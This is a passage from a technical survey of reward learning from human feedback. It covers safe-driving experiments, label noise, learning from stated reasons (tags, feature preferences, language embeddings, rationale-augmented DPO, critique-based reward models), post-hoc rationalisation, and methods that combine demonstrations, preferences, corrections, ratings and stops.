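To see how good the world model has to be, Kazantzidis and colleagues trained one on only 25 recorded episodes and another on only 10. A user drove and labelled clips again for each. With 25 episodes, the world model could barely reproduce bends, but the car still drove fairly well, and DROPJ's performance dropped less than DROPe's on both measures. With 10, the planner failed and the car could do only trivial driving. The obstacle version normally needed more recordings.

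The team also describes, without giving figures, how the car drove when the game was changed after training. It could drive the track in the opposite direction and handle a wider road. It still drove well when only the road or only the grass changed colour, but much worse when both did, probably because the reward model had learned to recognise the two surfaces by colour.

Driving in the simulator is harmless, but the simulator needs recordings of unsafe behaviour. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest using past failures or controlled mistakes, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. For catastrophic hazards such as cliffs, they would treat being close to the hazard as unsafe, so that nobody has to record a car going over the edge.

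Rahtz and colleagues provide some evidence that recordings of accidents may not be necessary. Their contractors spent 160 hours exploring the game and were told to avoid danger, but sometimes fell off an edge or touched a forbidden block. The researchers removed all recordings with such mistakes, trained a new world model and collected new feedback on its clips. The finished agent's safety did not change significantly. However, this approach depends on signs of danger before an accident. Contractors could give low scores to clips of the agent near an edge, but a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go. DROPJ has not been tested this way, and its user needs a simulator that can show driving on the grass.

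### Wrong and disputed labels

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes by changing answers at random and retraining the reward models. When they corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, DROPJ's return fell slightly and its grass rate stayed near its minimum. DROP and DROPe got much worse, as expected if the lower label for ordinary reasons protects DROPJ from such mistakes.

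Mistakes about pairs with at least one unsafe clip were more damaging. DROPJ's grass rate held up to some extent with 10% of these answers wrong, but the method failed above about 15%. Comparing this 15% with the 60% for other pairs exaggerates the difference, because most pairs contained an unsafe clip. Of the 428 pairs that at least one of the study's two annotators answered, 325 contained an unsafe clip and 103 did not, so 15% of the first group is about 49 pairs and 60% of the second is about 62.

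The team also outlined a way to catch mistakes in users' answers. Several reward models, trained on answers known to be correct, predict each new answer, and the program asks the user to check any answer that differs too much from the prediction. In a preliminary test with deliberately corrupted answers, the method easily found clear oversights.

The researchers asked a second annotator to label all 600 DROPJ pairs. On the 390 pairs that both annotators answered, they disagreed on 2% of the safety-critical pairs and 23% of the others. Both skipped 172 pairs, and only one of them skipped the other 38. Both annotators understood the labelling rules well, so untrained users might disagree more often.

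With a reward model trained on the second annotator's answers, the car had an average return of 2,086 and again stayed off the grass entirely. This is the study's only repetition of DROPJ with another person's answers, and it supports the main safety result better than more test drives with the first model would. The one visible difference was that the second car drove close to the edge of the road slightly more often, probably because the second annotator had accepted as safe some borderline clips that the first had marked unsafe or skipped.

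## Training the reward model to predict or read the reasons

DROPJ converts the owner's reason into a number and then discards the reason. Other methods keep the reason as separate information. They can train the reward model to predict reason tags, ask for preferences about named features, map spoken or written feedback into the same space as trajectories, or train a language model on written explanations.

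### What a reason adds to a choice

A reason is evidence about the reward if owners with different rewards would explain the same choice differently. By the chain rule of probability,

P(choice and reason | reward) = P(choice | reward) × P(reason | choice, reward).

The Bradley–Terry model supplies the first factor. The second requires an assumption about how people explain themselves.

Suppose the owner prefers clip B to clip A "because of the grass", and that a careful owner who made this choice would give that reason with probability 0.9, but a speed-only owner with probability 0.05. The probability of both the choice and the reason is then 0.73 × 0.9 = 0.66 for a careful owner and 0.27 × 0.05 = 0.013 for a speed-only owner. If the two types were equally likely at the start, the probability that the owner is careful rises to 0.66 ÷ (0.66 + 0.013), or about 0.98, compared with 0.73 from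 the choice alone.

The extra gain depends entirely on the two assumed numbers. An owner who cares only about speed picks clip B over clip A only by mistake, but may still mention the grass when asked for a reason, because avoiding it is the only thing clip B does better. If both kinds of owner would cite the grass equally often, the reason adds no information and the belief stays at 0.73.

The rule used to simulate reasons in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a result close to this pessimistic case. Under this rule, the probability of citing a feature is proportional to exp(advantage), where the advantage is the part of the return difference that comes from that feature. Under "careful", clip B has an advantage of 2 on grass and −1 on tiles, so the owner cites the grass 95% of the time. Under "speed only",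 the advantages are 0 and −1, and the owner still cites the grass 73% of the time. The belief in "careful" then rises to 0.78 instead of 0.98.

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, use a language model in place of hand-set probabilities. Their reward is a weighted sum of concepts such as safety and scenery. The language model reads everything the person has said and proposes several sets of weights. The probability of a candidate set w is then proportional to

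P(choices | w) × exp(−k × average distance between w and the proposed weights),

where k controls how much the program trusts the language model.

After five answers from a simulated person in a route-planning task, MAPLE predicted new preferences with 85% to 88% accuracy, depending on the language model. B-REX, a Bayesian method that learns only from choices, reached 79%. In a simulated household task, MAPLE reached 83% to 92% and B-REX 82%. But GPT-4o-mini inferred badly wrong weights from some instructions in the household task, so the agent's excess cost with that model was 3.90, compared with 1.40 for B-REX.

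These results are weak evidence about the value of reasons in particular, because MAPLE also received a written instruction at the start, such as a request for a safe and scenic route, and B-REX did not. In the route-planning task, the direction of MAPLE's weights hardly changed as more answers arrived, so most of the information probably came from that instruction. The simulated person's later comments in this task specified only the type of car, and only about one answer in five included a comment.

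### Predicting reason tags

The simplest way to train a neural network on reasons is to give it a second output that predicts them. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated off-road robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People compared two drives with the same start, goal and obstacles, then ticked one or more tags to explain their preference, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

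The network's hidden layer converts measurements from each step, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, into an internal representation. One output turns this into a reward for the step. The other averages the representation over the whole clip and predicts a probability p for each tag. For the preferred clip,

tag loss = −sum over tags of [c × log p + (1 − c) × log(1 − p)],

where c is 1 if the person ticked the tag and 0 otherwise. The full training objective is

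preference loss + 0.2 × tag loss + 0.001 × regularisation,

and the regularisation term penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next.

Learning to predict tags can change the reward only through a hidden layer shared by the tag and reward outputs. Our driving example has no hidden layer. Its reward is a weighted sum of tiles and grass, so a tag loss would leave both weights unchanged. In a larger network, learning to predict "safe clearance" can make the hidden layer represent obstacles more clearly, but the reward output may not use that information, so a correctly predicted tag may not be the reason for the score.

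Nayak and colleagues collected 350 comparisons and used 90% for training and 10% for validation. They trained four versions of the reward model and froze each one. With each version, they then trained a navigation policy on the ordinary task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the frozen model's reward. Three annotators compared matched pairs of drives without knowing which policy produced each drive, and could skip a pair. The last column shows how often they preferred each policy's drives.

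| Reward weight | Training objective | Success | Obstacle clearance | Annotators' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Preferences only | 66.7% | 1.82 | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | With tags | 73.3% | 1.90 | 65.4% |
| 0.1 | With regularisation | 75.0% | 1.80 | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | With both | 78.3% | 1.99 | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Preferences only | 65.0% | 1.78 | 23.1% |
| 0.2 | With tags | 68.3% | 2.01 | 66.6% |
| 0.2 | With regularisation | 81.7% | 2.05 | 81.8% |
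| 0.2 | With both | 73.3% | 2.18 | 80.0% |

At the lower weight, tags raised the success rate from 66.7% to 73.3%, but regularisation alone, which uses no reasons, raised it to 75.0%. With the annotators, regularisation also did at least as well as tags at both weights. Adding tags to regularisation raised success by about 3 points at the lower weight and reduced it by about 8 at the higher one. Each method had 30 test drives, so a difference of 7 points is about two drives.

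The best evidence that the tags help is obstacle clearance, which rose in all four comparisons. People gave safe clearance as one of their reasons, so an effect should appear there. The improvement exceeded the spread between runs only at the higher of the two weights. The preference-only model was also a weak baseline. In a separate comparison, a policy trained on the task reward alone succeeded 67.5% of the time, so adding the preference-only model's reward brought no visible benefit. The tags may therefore have helped partly by reducing overfitting, which regularisation can do more easily.

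Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, asks people to mark the steps that mattered instead of choosing a tag. This addresses the problem that a preference label applies to a whole clip. For each step, the program measures saliency, meaning how strongly the reward would respond to small changes in the state or action. It then adds two terms to the preference loss:

total loss = preference loss + 0.25 × mismatch between saliency and marked steps + 0.23 × total saliency.

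The second term encourages the model to be sensitive at the steps the person marked. The third keeps the explanation sparse, on the assumption that only a few steps matter.

This also needs a flexible network. If the reward is a weighted sum of tiles and grass, it is equally sensitive to grass at every step, so marking the moment when clip A leaves the road could not make that step stand out. Saliency also has no sign. A marked step has to affect the reward, but only the preference label indicates whether the step was good or bad.

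Karalus tested the method on three simulated walking and running robots, with 700 comparisons and ten runs per condition. The average learning curve was better on all three, but with error-free feedback the difference was conclusive only for the one-legged Hopper. Methods with and without explanations eventually reached the same performance. A program, rather than a person, marked the "important" steps by extracting them from an already trained policy, so the test doesn't show whether the faster learning would justify the extra labelling effort.

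### Preferences over named features

If the reward is a sum of separate terms, a person can compare two options one feature at a time. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask for these answers along with the overall choice. A careful owner would prefer clip B overall, clip A for its tiles and clip B for its grass. Each feature answer has its own Bradley–Terry probability, based on the difference in reward for that feature alone, and the total loss is

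(1 − m) × loss on overall choices + m × loss on feature answers.

A value of 0.5 for m worked best in their experiments.

We repeat the earlier update from the "speed only" weights, (0.5, 0), with a step size of 0.1. The choice of B over A alone changed both weights by 0.15, to (0.35, 0.15). Including the two feature answers gives (0.45, 0.12) instead. The grass penalty now changes more than twice as much as the tile weight, because the answer about tiles offsets part of the decrease in the tile weight.

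Peng and colleagues also use the features a person doesn't mention when explaining a choice. Their program treats these features as irrelevant to that choice, swaps their values between the two options, and keeps the label. If the owner prefers clip B "because of the grass", the program creates a new pair in which the preferred clip covers 8 tiles with no grass and the rejected one covers 6 tiles with two steps on grass.

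The owner would agree with that new label. However, a model can fit the original and swapped pairs equally well only if its tile weight is zero, and the careful owner values tiles. Swapping can also create a false label, because an unmentioned feature may still matter, even if it matters less than the stated one. Suppose the preferred clip covers 12 tiles with no grass, the rejected clip covers 4 tiles with two steps on grass, and the owner again mentions only the grass. After the swap, the "preferred" clip covers 4 tiles with no grass, and the other covers 12 with two steps on grass. Their returns under "careful" are 2 and 4, so the new label contradicts the owner's preference.

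Peng and colleagues tested the method by having programs and people choose mushrooms described by six features, such as colour and smell. With simulated answers, combining feature preferences and swapping needed fewer examples than either alone, and plain comparisons did worst. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features affected the reward, as expected if not mentioning a feature means being indifferent to it. In a flight-booking task, GPT-4 converted people's own descriptions of what they wanted into lists of relevant features, and the method still learned faster than plain comparisons.

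A study with 36 people supported the simulated results. Each participant answered 30 questions in one of three formats, with 12 people per format. Those who compared features found the task harder, were more frustrated, and took longer than those who gave only overall choices. Those who compared features and also described the important ones showed no significant increase on any of these measures. It seems unlikely that doing more work caused less strain, so differences between such small groups may explain part of this result. The researchers also gave participants a reward function and taught them to calculate it, so participants could look up the correct reason, whereas an owner judging a drive has to introspect.

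### Language in the same space as trajectories

Named features require someone to list them in advance. A more flexible approach represents sentences and trajectories as vectors in one space, so that a sentence becomes a direction in which a trajectory can change. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) show a person one robot trajectory and ask for an improvement, such as "move farther from the stove".

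The program first has to learn what such sentences mean. Its training data consist of pairs of trajectories with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. If φ is a trajectory's vector and s is the sentence's vector,

alignment loss = −log σ(s · (φ(second) − φ(first))),

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is low when the sentence points from the first trajectory to the second. At this stage, "faster" is only a description, and nobody has said whether faster is better.

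The person's feedback then trains the reward model. Adding s to the vector φ of the trajectory they saw gives an imaginary improved trajectory, φ + s, and the reward loss is

−log P(φ + s preferred to φ) − δ × average log P(φ + s preferred to φ + s′),

where each s′ is a different sentence the person could have said and δ is a weight. The second term assumes that people mention the change that would help most.

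Suppose the space has only two axes, tiles and grass. Clip A is at (8, 2), "less grass" moves it to (8, 1), and "more tiles" would move it to (9, 2). When the owner says "less grass", the first term trains the model to score (8, 1) above (8, 2). These points differ only in grass, so the tile weight is unaffected. The second term trains the model to score (8, 1) above (9, 2), which means that avoiding one step on grass is worth more than covering one extra tile. This is correct for the careful owner, but the model would learn a false tradeoff between grass and tiles from an owner who comments on whatever they noticed last.

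Ten people tried this method and ordinary comparisons on a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. They gave 20 answers with each method and periodically rated the trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest. These ratings were significantly higher overall with language feedback, and average scores in the final survey were 23.9% higher. Each answer took 11.3% less time, even with typing, because people watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine of the ten considered language feedback time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but eight considered comparisons convenient, compared with six for language feedback. In a further study with ten people, choosing informative trajectories instead of random ones raised survey scores by 8.31%, but the improvement in trajectory ratings was not statistically significant.

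The time saving does not include the initial training, which used hundreds of robot trajectories and sentences. Hirota and colleagues wrote short descriptions of three hand-designed features (speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon), and a language model expanded these into 496 sentences. They acknowledge that the method has trouble with objects absent from this training and with vague remarks such as "Be careful around that stove."

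Hwang and colleagues use a similar space for reasons that accompany a choice. Their method, ReCouPLe, splits each trajectory's vector into a part that lies along the direction of the stated reason and a part at right angles to it. The reward splits the same way, into r_reason and r_rest. The stricter of two versions minimises

Bradley–Terry loss using r_reason alone + weight × (r_rest of first − r_rest of second)²,

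plus a term that limits how much of the total reward r_reason can account for. The stated reason then has to explain the preference by itself. The squared term again treats unmentioned differences as irrelevant, which is why a second version only requires the reason to matter more than everything else.

The researchers tested ReCouPLe on a robot arm that was meant to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube in each task always had the same colour, so a model could mistakenly learn to prefer that colour. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows average accuracy on the swapped pairs for models that learned from numerical descriptions of the scene and for models that learned from images.

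| Method | Numerical, two tasks | Numerical, four tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| Added reason loss | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |

The method in the middle row adds a loss for the reason, as tag prediction does. This made little difference with numerical descriptions but helped considerably with images, where the network has more to learn about which parts of the input matter. Restricting which part of the reward can explain the choice usually worked much better, though it added little when the models had numerical descriptions of four tasks.

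Accuracy on the task of picking up a cube was 78% when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons and 82% when every pair had one. A user might therefore need to explain only some choices. But a program wrote all the reasons, and in this test it always gave the true one, that the cube was larger. When Hwang and colleagues drew varied reasons from the exp(advantage) rule in other robot tasks, accuracy on a new task rose from 55% to 66%.

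### Written reasons in language-model training

For a language model, the reason can be ordinary text. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add such text to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy from preferences without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces each response's return with a multiple of

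log(probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the original policy).

The version with reasons has the loss

DPO loss − γ × log P(reason | prompt, responses, choice),

where γ sets the weight of the reason. The second term trains the policy to write the explanation as well as to favour the better response. This is the same chain rule as in the driving example, but the probability of a reason now comes from the language model itself instead of an assumption about the owner.

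Just and colleagues had a language model write the reasons by asking it to explain existing preference labels. On one dataset, GPT-4o judged the responses of a model trained with 3,000 explained pairs to be better than those of the starting model about 60% of the time. Ordinary DPO reached that level with about 9,000 pairs. Training with explanations also reduced the average length of responses from 2,021 to 364, probably because many of the explanations praised conciseness. General explanations worked faster than detailed ones, perhaps because reasons such as clarity apply to many examples.

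The content of the explanations matters. When the researchers shuffled them so that they no longer matched the responses, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the originals. A model trained on explanations that stated the opposite of the original reasons won 10%. These tests show that bad reasons are harmful, but they don't measure how much human reasons would add.

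A generative reward model writes a critique of two responses and then picks the better one. *RightDiff* describes recent work that checks the model's reasoning as well as its choice. With only two responses, a useless critique can still lead to the correct choice, and training that rewards only the choice will then reinforce that critique. In an example from *R-Align* (2026), the model picks the right response because of its bullet points, when the intended reason was empathy.

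Human critiques can provide a standard for the reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained reward models on 12,000 preference pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only. A helper model learns from the human critiques to write a checklist of points that a good critique of each pair should cover. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The score for the critique is

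q = 2 × matched ÷ (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect).

A critique that matches two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. For a correct choice, the reward model receives a reward of 1 + λ × q, where q is the critique's score and λ is a weight. It receives 0 for a wrong choice, however good the critique, and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. When every attempt at a pair fails, the program shows the model the checklist and the model's mistakes, but not the right answer, and lets it try again.

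The table shows average accuracy on seven reward-model benchmarks for two base models.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Copying human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Rewarding correct choices only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RC-GRPO, which rewards agreement with human critiques | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF, which also predicts that reward where critiques are missing | 66.3% | 67.2% |
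| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Human critiques did not always improve accuracy. RM-NLHF, from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), trains another model to estimate the critique reward for pairs that have only a label. In this comparison, neither RM-NLHF nor RC-GRPO did clearly better than rewarding only correct choices. EnGRICH gained about 3 points, but only when it extended the critique rewards beyond the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. Without that step, the Gemma version averaged 67.4%, the same as when only correct choices were rewarded.

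The critique reward improved reasoning more than accuracy. Removing it lowered the Gemma version's average accuracy from 70.3% to about 68.2% and raised the share of correct choices with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones. Better critiques also seemed to make the reward model more useful for training. A policy trained with EnGRICH scored 87.1% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 84.8% before training and 83.7% after training with the choice-only reward model.

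Developers can also try to recover the missing reasons from existing labels. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes a reward model for generated images that writes critiques before it gives scores. A program generates explanations that fit known preferences, filters them for consistency, and uses them as training data. The model needed 10 to 20 times less training data than comparable ones. Generating explanations is much cheaper than asking people for them, but an explanation that fits a label may not be the labeler's actual reason.

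### Reasons invented after the choice

People's explanations may not be their real reasons either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 online participants compared pairs of AI responses, and the experimenters secretly swapped four of each person's recorded choices. Thirty-nine people missed all four swaps. Participants who missed a swap then justified the response they had rejected, and their justifications were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and timing, so a program could not use either to filter out invented reasons.

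Some of the justifications did contain traces of the original choice, so people had not entirely lost track of their preferences. Many participants may also not have felt strongly about the responses, which were unfamiliar text. An owner who has just watched a car leave the road may be harder to fool.

Invented reasons make the assumed probabilities in the driving example too optimistic. Suppose a speed-only owner who chose clip B makes up an explanation from the most visible difference half the time, and when they do, they cite the grass with probability 0.9. Their overall probability of citing the grass rises from 0.05 to 0.475, and the belief in "careful" reaches 0.84 instead of 0.98.

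Few of the experiments above test their methods against this problem. Karalus, Hwang and colleagues, and Mahmud and colleagues used explanations generated by programs that knew the true reward. Peng and colleagues told the participants in their user study which reward to apply, and Just and colleagues used explanations that a language model wrote after seeing the answer. Nayak and colleagues, Hirota and colleagues, and Li and colleagues used people's feedback about their own judgements, but they measured whether the feedback improved the results, which doesn't establish that it described the real cause of each choice.

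A program can test a stated reason by asking for another choice. If the owner cites the grass, the program can show clip B beside a clip with the same number of tiles and two steps on grass. A careful owner would choose clip B 88% of the time, and a speed-only owner 50%. If the owner chose clip B, the program's belief in "careful" would rise from 0.84 to 0.90, without counting the owner's explanation twice.

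## Fitting one reward model to several kinds of feedback

The car's owner has now driven clip B, preferred it to clip A and given the grass as the reason. The demonstration, the preference and the reason are all evidence about the same reward, but they differ in how informative and reliable they are. The simplest methods learn from each kind of feedback in turn, while others fit a single reward model to all of them at once.

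### Feedback as a choice between options

Jeon and colleagues describe different kinds of feedback in the same way, by the options the person chose from and the behaviour each option stands for.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips on the screen | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | The trajectory itself |
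| Switching the agent off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | Staying put from then on, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any trajectory that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punishment | What the agent did, or what the person had expected |

In the driving example, the set of options is {A, B} for the comparison and {A, B, C} for the demonstration. The choice formula then gives a probability for each piece of feedback. If the pieces are independent once the reward is fixed, their probabilities multiply:

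P(all feedback | reward) = product over pieces of [exp(beta × return of the chosen option) ÷ sum of exp(beta × return) over its options].

Each kind of feedback can have its own beta. With beta at 1 for both, a careful owner would drive clip B and then prefer it to clip A with probability 0.58 × 0.73 = 0.42. For a speed-only owner, the probability is 0.24 × 0.27 = 0.066. The belief in "careful" rises from 0.50 to 0.86, compared with 0.70 from the demonstration alone and 0.73 from the comparison alone. Multiplying the probabilities overstates the evidence if the owner prefers clip B partly because it was their own drive.

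A program has to guess which options the demonstrator was choosing from. If the owner never thought of cutting across the grass, clip A was not an option. Both kinds of owner would then choose B over C with the same probability, so the demonstration should have left the belief at 0.50.

### Replacing a demonstration with comparisons

No program can add up exp(return) over every possible drive, so several methods compare the demonstration with a sample of alternatives. Treating the demonstrated drive, clip B, as two answers, "B over A" and "B over C", raises the belief in "careful" to 0.73, close to the 0.70 from the full formula.

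The approximation gets worse as the sample grows, because it treats one choice as many independent ones. If the sample contains ten drives that resemble clip A, ten separate answers raise the belief above 0.9999. Using the same ten drives in place of clip A in the full formula gives 0.85, and adding more copies could never raise it above 0.88. When a method adds up such comparisons, the number of alternatives determines how much the demonstration counts. Averaging the comparisons avoids this, as does treating the demonstration as a single choice from the whole sample.

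### Demonstrations first, preferences afterwards

Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced a method called DemPref that uses demonstrations to form a rough belief about the reward and preferences to refine it. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, developed it further. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the program works as follows:

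1. Collect one or more demonstrations.
2. Give each candidate set of weights a probability proportional to prior × exp(beta × total return of the demonstrations).
3. Ask the person to compare two trajectories, multiply each candidate's probability by the probability of the answer, and repeat.
4. Stop when no remaining question is worth the effort of answering it.

The second step leaves out the divisor of the choice formula, as Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm did. For clip B the exponent is beta × 6 × tile weight. It doesn't include the grass weight because clip B has no steps on grass, so the program learns nothing directly from the owner's avoidance of grass. A feature such as distance from the grass would fix this, and the robot tasks in the study used such features. Bıyık and colleagues set beta for demonstrations to only 0.02 in most experiments, so a demonstration shifts the belief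 but doesn't settle it.

Bıyık and colleagues first tested DemPref with simulated users on a driving task, a spacecraft landing and a robot arm. A planner with access to the true reward supplied the demonstrations. Without demonstrations, DemPref needed 30 questions on the driving task, 35 on the landing and 20 on the arm to learn weights as good as those it learned from one demonstration and 10 questions. Three demonstrations worked better than one on the landing and, early on, in driving. On the arm, three worked worse than one, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the arm demonstrations, since several poor ones make the program assign high probability to the wrong weights.

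Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations. The researchers chose these amounts because they had given similar accuracy in simulation. In new layouts, participants judged that the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and they preferred DemPref for future use. The robot trained with inverse reinforcement learning often failed to reach for the goal because its learned reward penalized the obstacle too heavily. Many participants had trouble steering the arm with a keyboard, so the study shows the value of preferences when demonstrations are hard to give. Participants did not rate DemPref as significantly easier, and several complained about the 45 seconds it took to generate each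 question.

Bıyık and colleagues also offer a proof that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last. A demonstration provides the same amount of information whenever it is collected, but the program can choose better questions after seeing it. The argument holds for a single question. For a series, it assumes that picking the best next question each time also produces the best series, which is not guaranteed. In simulations, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

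### One loss over all the comparisons

DemPref requires someone to list the right features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) replaces the weighted sum of those features with a neural network and turns all feedback into comparisons. It also adds corrections, in which a person pushes the robot arm partway through a movement to change its path.

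For each demonstration, the program adds smooth random disturbances to produce nearby alternatives, and trains the network to score the original higher. A correction has to score higher than both the movement it replaced and disturbed copies of itself. Preferences enter as they are. The total is

loss = demonstration loss + correction loss + preference loss,

where each part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Engineers can change the balance through the number of comparisons of each kind, and Mehta and Losey gave the three kinds equal importance. The program retrains three such networks after every piece of feedback, then searches for the path with the highest combined score.

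The first test used 15 simulated people, each giving six pieces of feedback on how to carry a cup. The same method produced better paths from an even mixture of all three kinds of feedback than from any one or two kinds. Some of that benefit may come from the timing of the feedback. Corrections alone also did better than demonstrations alone, and Mehta and Losey attribute this to the robot updating after each correction, which lets the person respond to what it has just learned.

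In the study with real people, 15 participants each taught a robot arm one of three tasks, again with six pieces of feedback per method. The mixed method's paths were significantly closer to ideal than those of two competing methods on all three tasks. It beat the third competitor, which copies demonstrated actions, on only one. Each task had just five participants. The competitors also used different learning algorithms from the mixed method, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of mixing feedback.

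In a simulation comparing DemPref with Mehta and Losey's network, each of 500 simulated people gave one demonstration and answered 10 questions. Their rewards depended on three features. When DemPref had all three, it did better than the network. With one feature missing, it did worse, and its performance fell as more answers came in, because it fitted every answer using the two features it had. A driving program with no grass feature would fail in the same way, attributing each answer about grass to speed.

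Disturbing a demonstration also has limits. Small sideways nudges to clip B would sometimes put the car on the grass, so the network would learn that grass is bad. They would not produce a very different route, so the comparisons would contain no information about one. The technique also needs a setting where a slightly altered trajectory is still possible. For example, randomly changing the pixels of a road image rarely produces an image of another road.

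Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid the problem by using only trajectories that the agent or a person has actually produced. Their method, LEOPARD, ranks good demonstrations above everything the agent does and bad demonstrations below it. For each item i in a ranking, the loss includes the negative logarithm of

exp(beta × return of i) ÷ [exp(beta × return of i) + sum of exp(beta × return) over everything ranked below i].

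Suppose the owner demonstrates clip B, the agent has produced clips A and C, and the owner adds clip D (no tiles and two steps on grass) as a bad demonstration. This feedback counts as three choices, which are B from all four clips, A over D, and C over D. The belief in "careful" becomes 0.73, barely more than the 0.70 from the good demonstration alone, because clip D is the worst clip under either hypothesis.

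LEOPARD cycles through asking for preferences on the agent's latest behaviour, fitting the reward model to all the feedback so far, and training the agent. If the total ranking loss falls below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the learned reward is consistent with every ranking, because one reversed pair would add at least that much. The loss cannot fall that low if answers contradict each other, since saying "A over B" once and "B over A" once adds at least 1.39.

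The weak point is the assumption that the agent never drives as well as the demonstrator. Once it does, minimising the loss still tends to lower the returns of its drives. Brown and colleagues had to relax the corresponding assumption about bad demonstrations in Cliff Walking, a grid task, because an untrained agent can fall off the cliff as often as a demonstrator who is trying to fall.

All the feedback was synthetic. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, or on its negative for bad examples, and the preferences came from a noisy formula. The table shows the final true return, averaged over 16 runs. The mixtures replaced some feedback of one kind with feedback of another instead of adding to the total. On Half Cheetah, for example, the options were 512 preferences, eight demonstrations, or 256 preferences and four demonstrations.

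| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, preferences | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, preferences and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| LEOPARD, good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| LEOPARD, all three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |
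| Demonstrations first, then preferences | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| Adversarial imitation with preferences | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |

The last two rows show competing methods that received preferences and good demonstrations, each at its best setting. LEOPARD beat both by a wide margin, but it also received a ranking of the demonstrations, which they couldn't use. The Cliff Walking figures exclude runs with extremely low returns. These were up to three of LEOPARD's 16 runs and seven of the 16 runs for one setting of the demonstrations-first method.

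The case for mixing kinds of feedback is much weaker than the case for LEOPARD itself. Good demonstrations alone gave the highest return in two of the four tasks, and combining them with preferences was best in one. Replacing half the good demonstrations with bad ones helped in Cliff Walking but cut the return by nearly half on Half Cheetah and three-quarters on Ant.

### A separate likelihood for each kind of feedback

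Some feedback does not convert naturally into comparisons. A rating of 2 out of 5 is a judgement about one clip, and when a supervisor stops the car, the timing matters too. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, keep each kind in its own form and write a separate probability formula, or likelihood, for it:

- **Preferences** follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- **Demonstrations** follow the step-by-step formula based on action values.
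- **Ratings** follow the same interval formula as the graded comparisons of Afsharrad and colleagues, with the return of a single clip in place of the difference between two.
- **Stops** become more likely as bad decisions accumulate.

For stops, let Δ be the amount by which the action taken falls short of the best available one, measured in action value. If the person has not yet intervened, the chance that they do so at step τ is

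1 − exp(−λ × sum over steps t up to τ of ρ^(τ − t) × Δ at step t),

where λ measures how strict the person is and ρ, between 0 and 1, makes older mistakes count less. Suppose every step on grass has a Δ of 1 for a careful owner, with λ at 1 and ρ at 0.1. The owner stops the car on the first such step with probability 0.63. If they don't, they stop it on the second with probability 0.67, so the probability of a stop at exactly the second step is 0.37 × 0.67, or about 0.25. If the grass is the best route for a speed-only owner, Δ is zero and so is the chance of a stop. The formula leaves no room for a stop made by accident, so with exact action values one such stop would rule out "speed only" completely.

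Sampling whole reward functions, as in the original Bayesian method, would be slow. MAVRL instead trains one network to output an average reward and a variance for each state or action, and a second network to estimate action values. Training maximises

sum over kinds of feedback of average log P(feedback | reward, action values)
− λ1 × distance of the learned reward distribution from the prior
+ λ2 × agreement between the rewards and the action values.

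As in the method of Bajgar and colleagues, the last term keeps the rewards consistent with the action values, so the program does not have to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward. At each update, the program draws a batch of each kind of feedback, samples rewards from the first network, scores each batch with the formula for that kind of feedback, and adjusts both networks.

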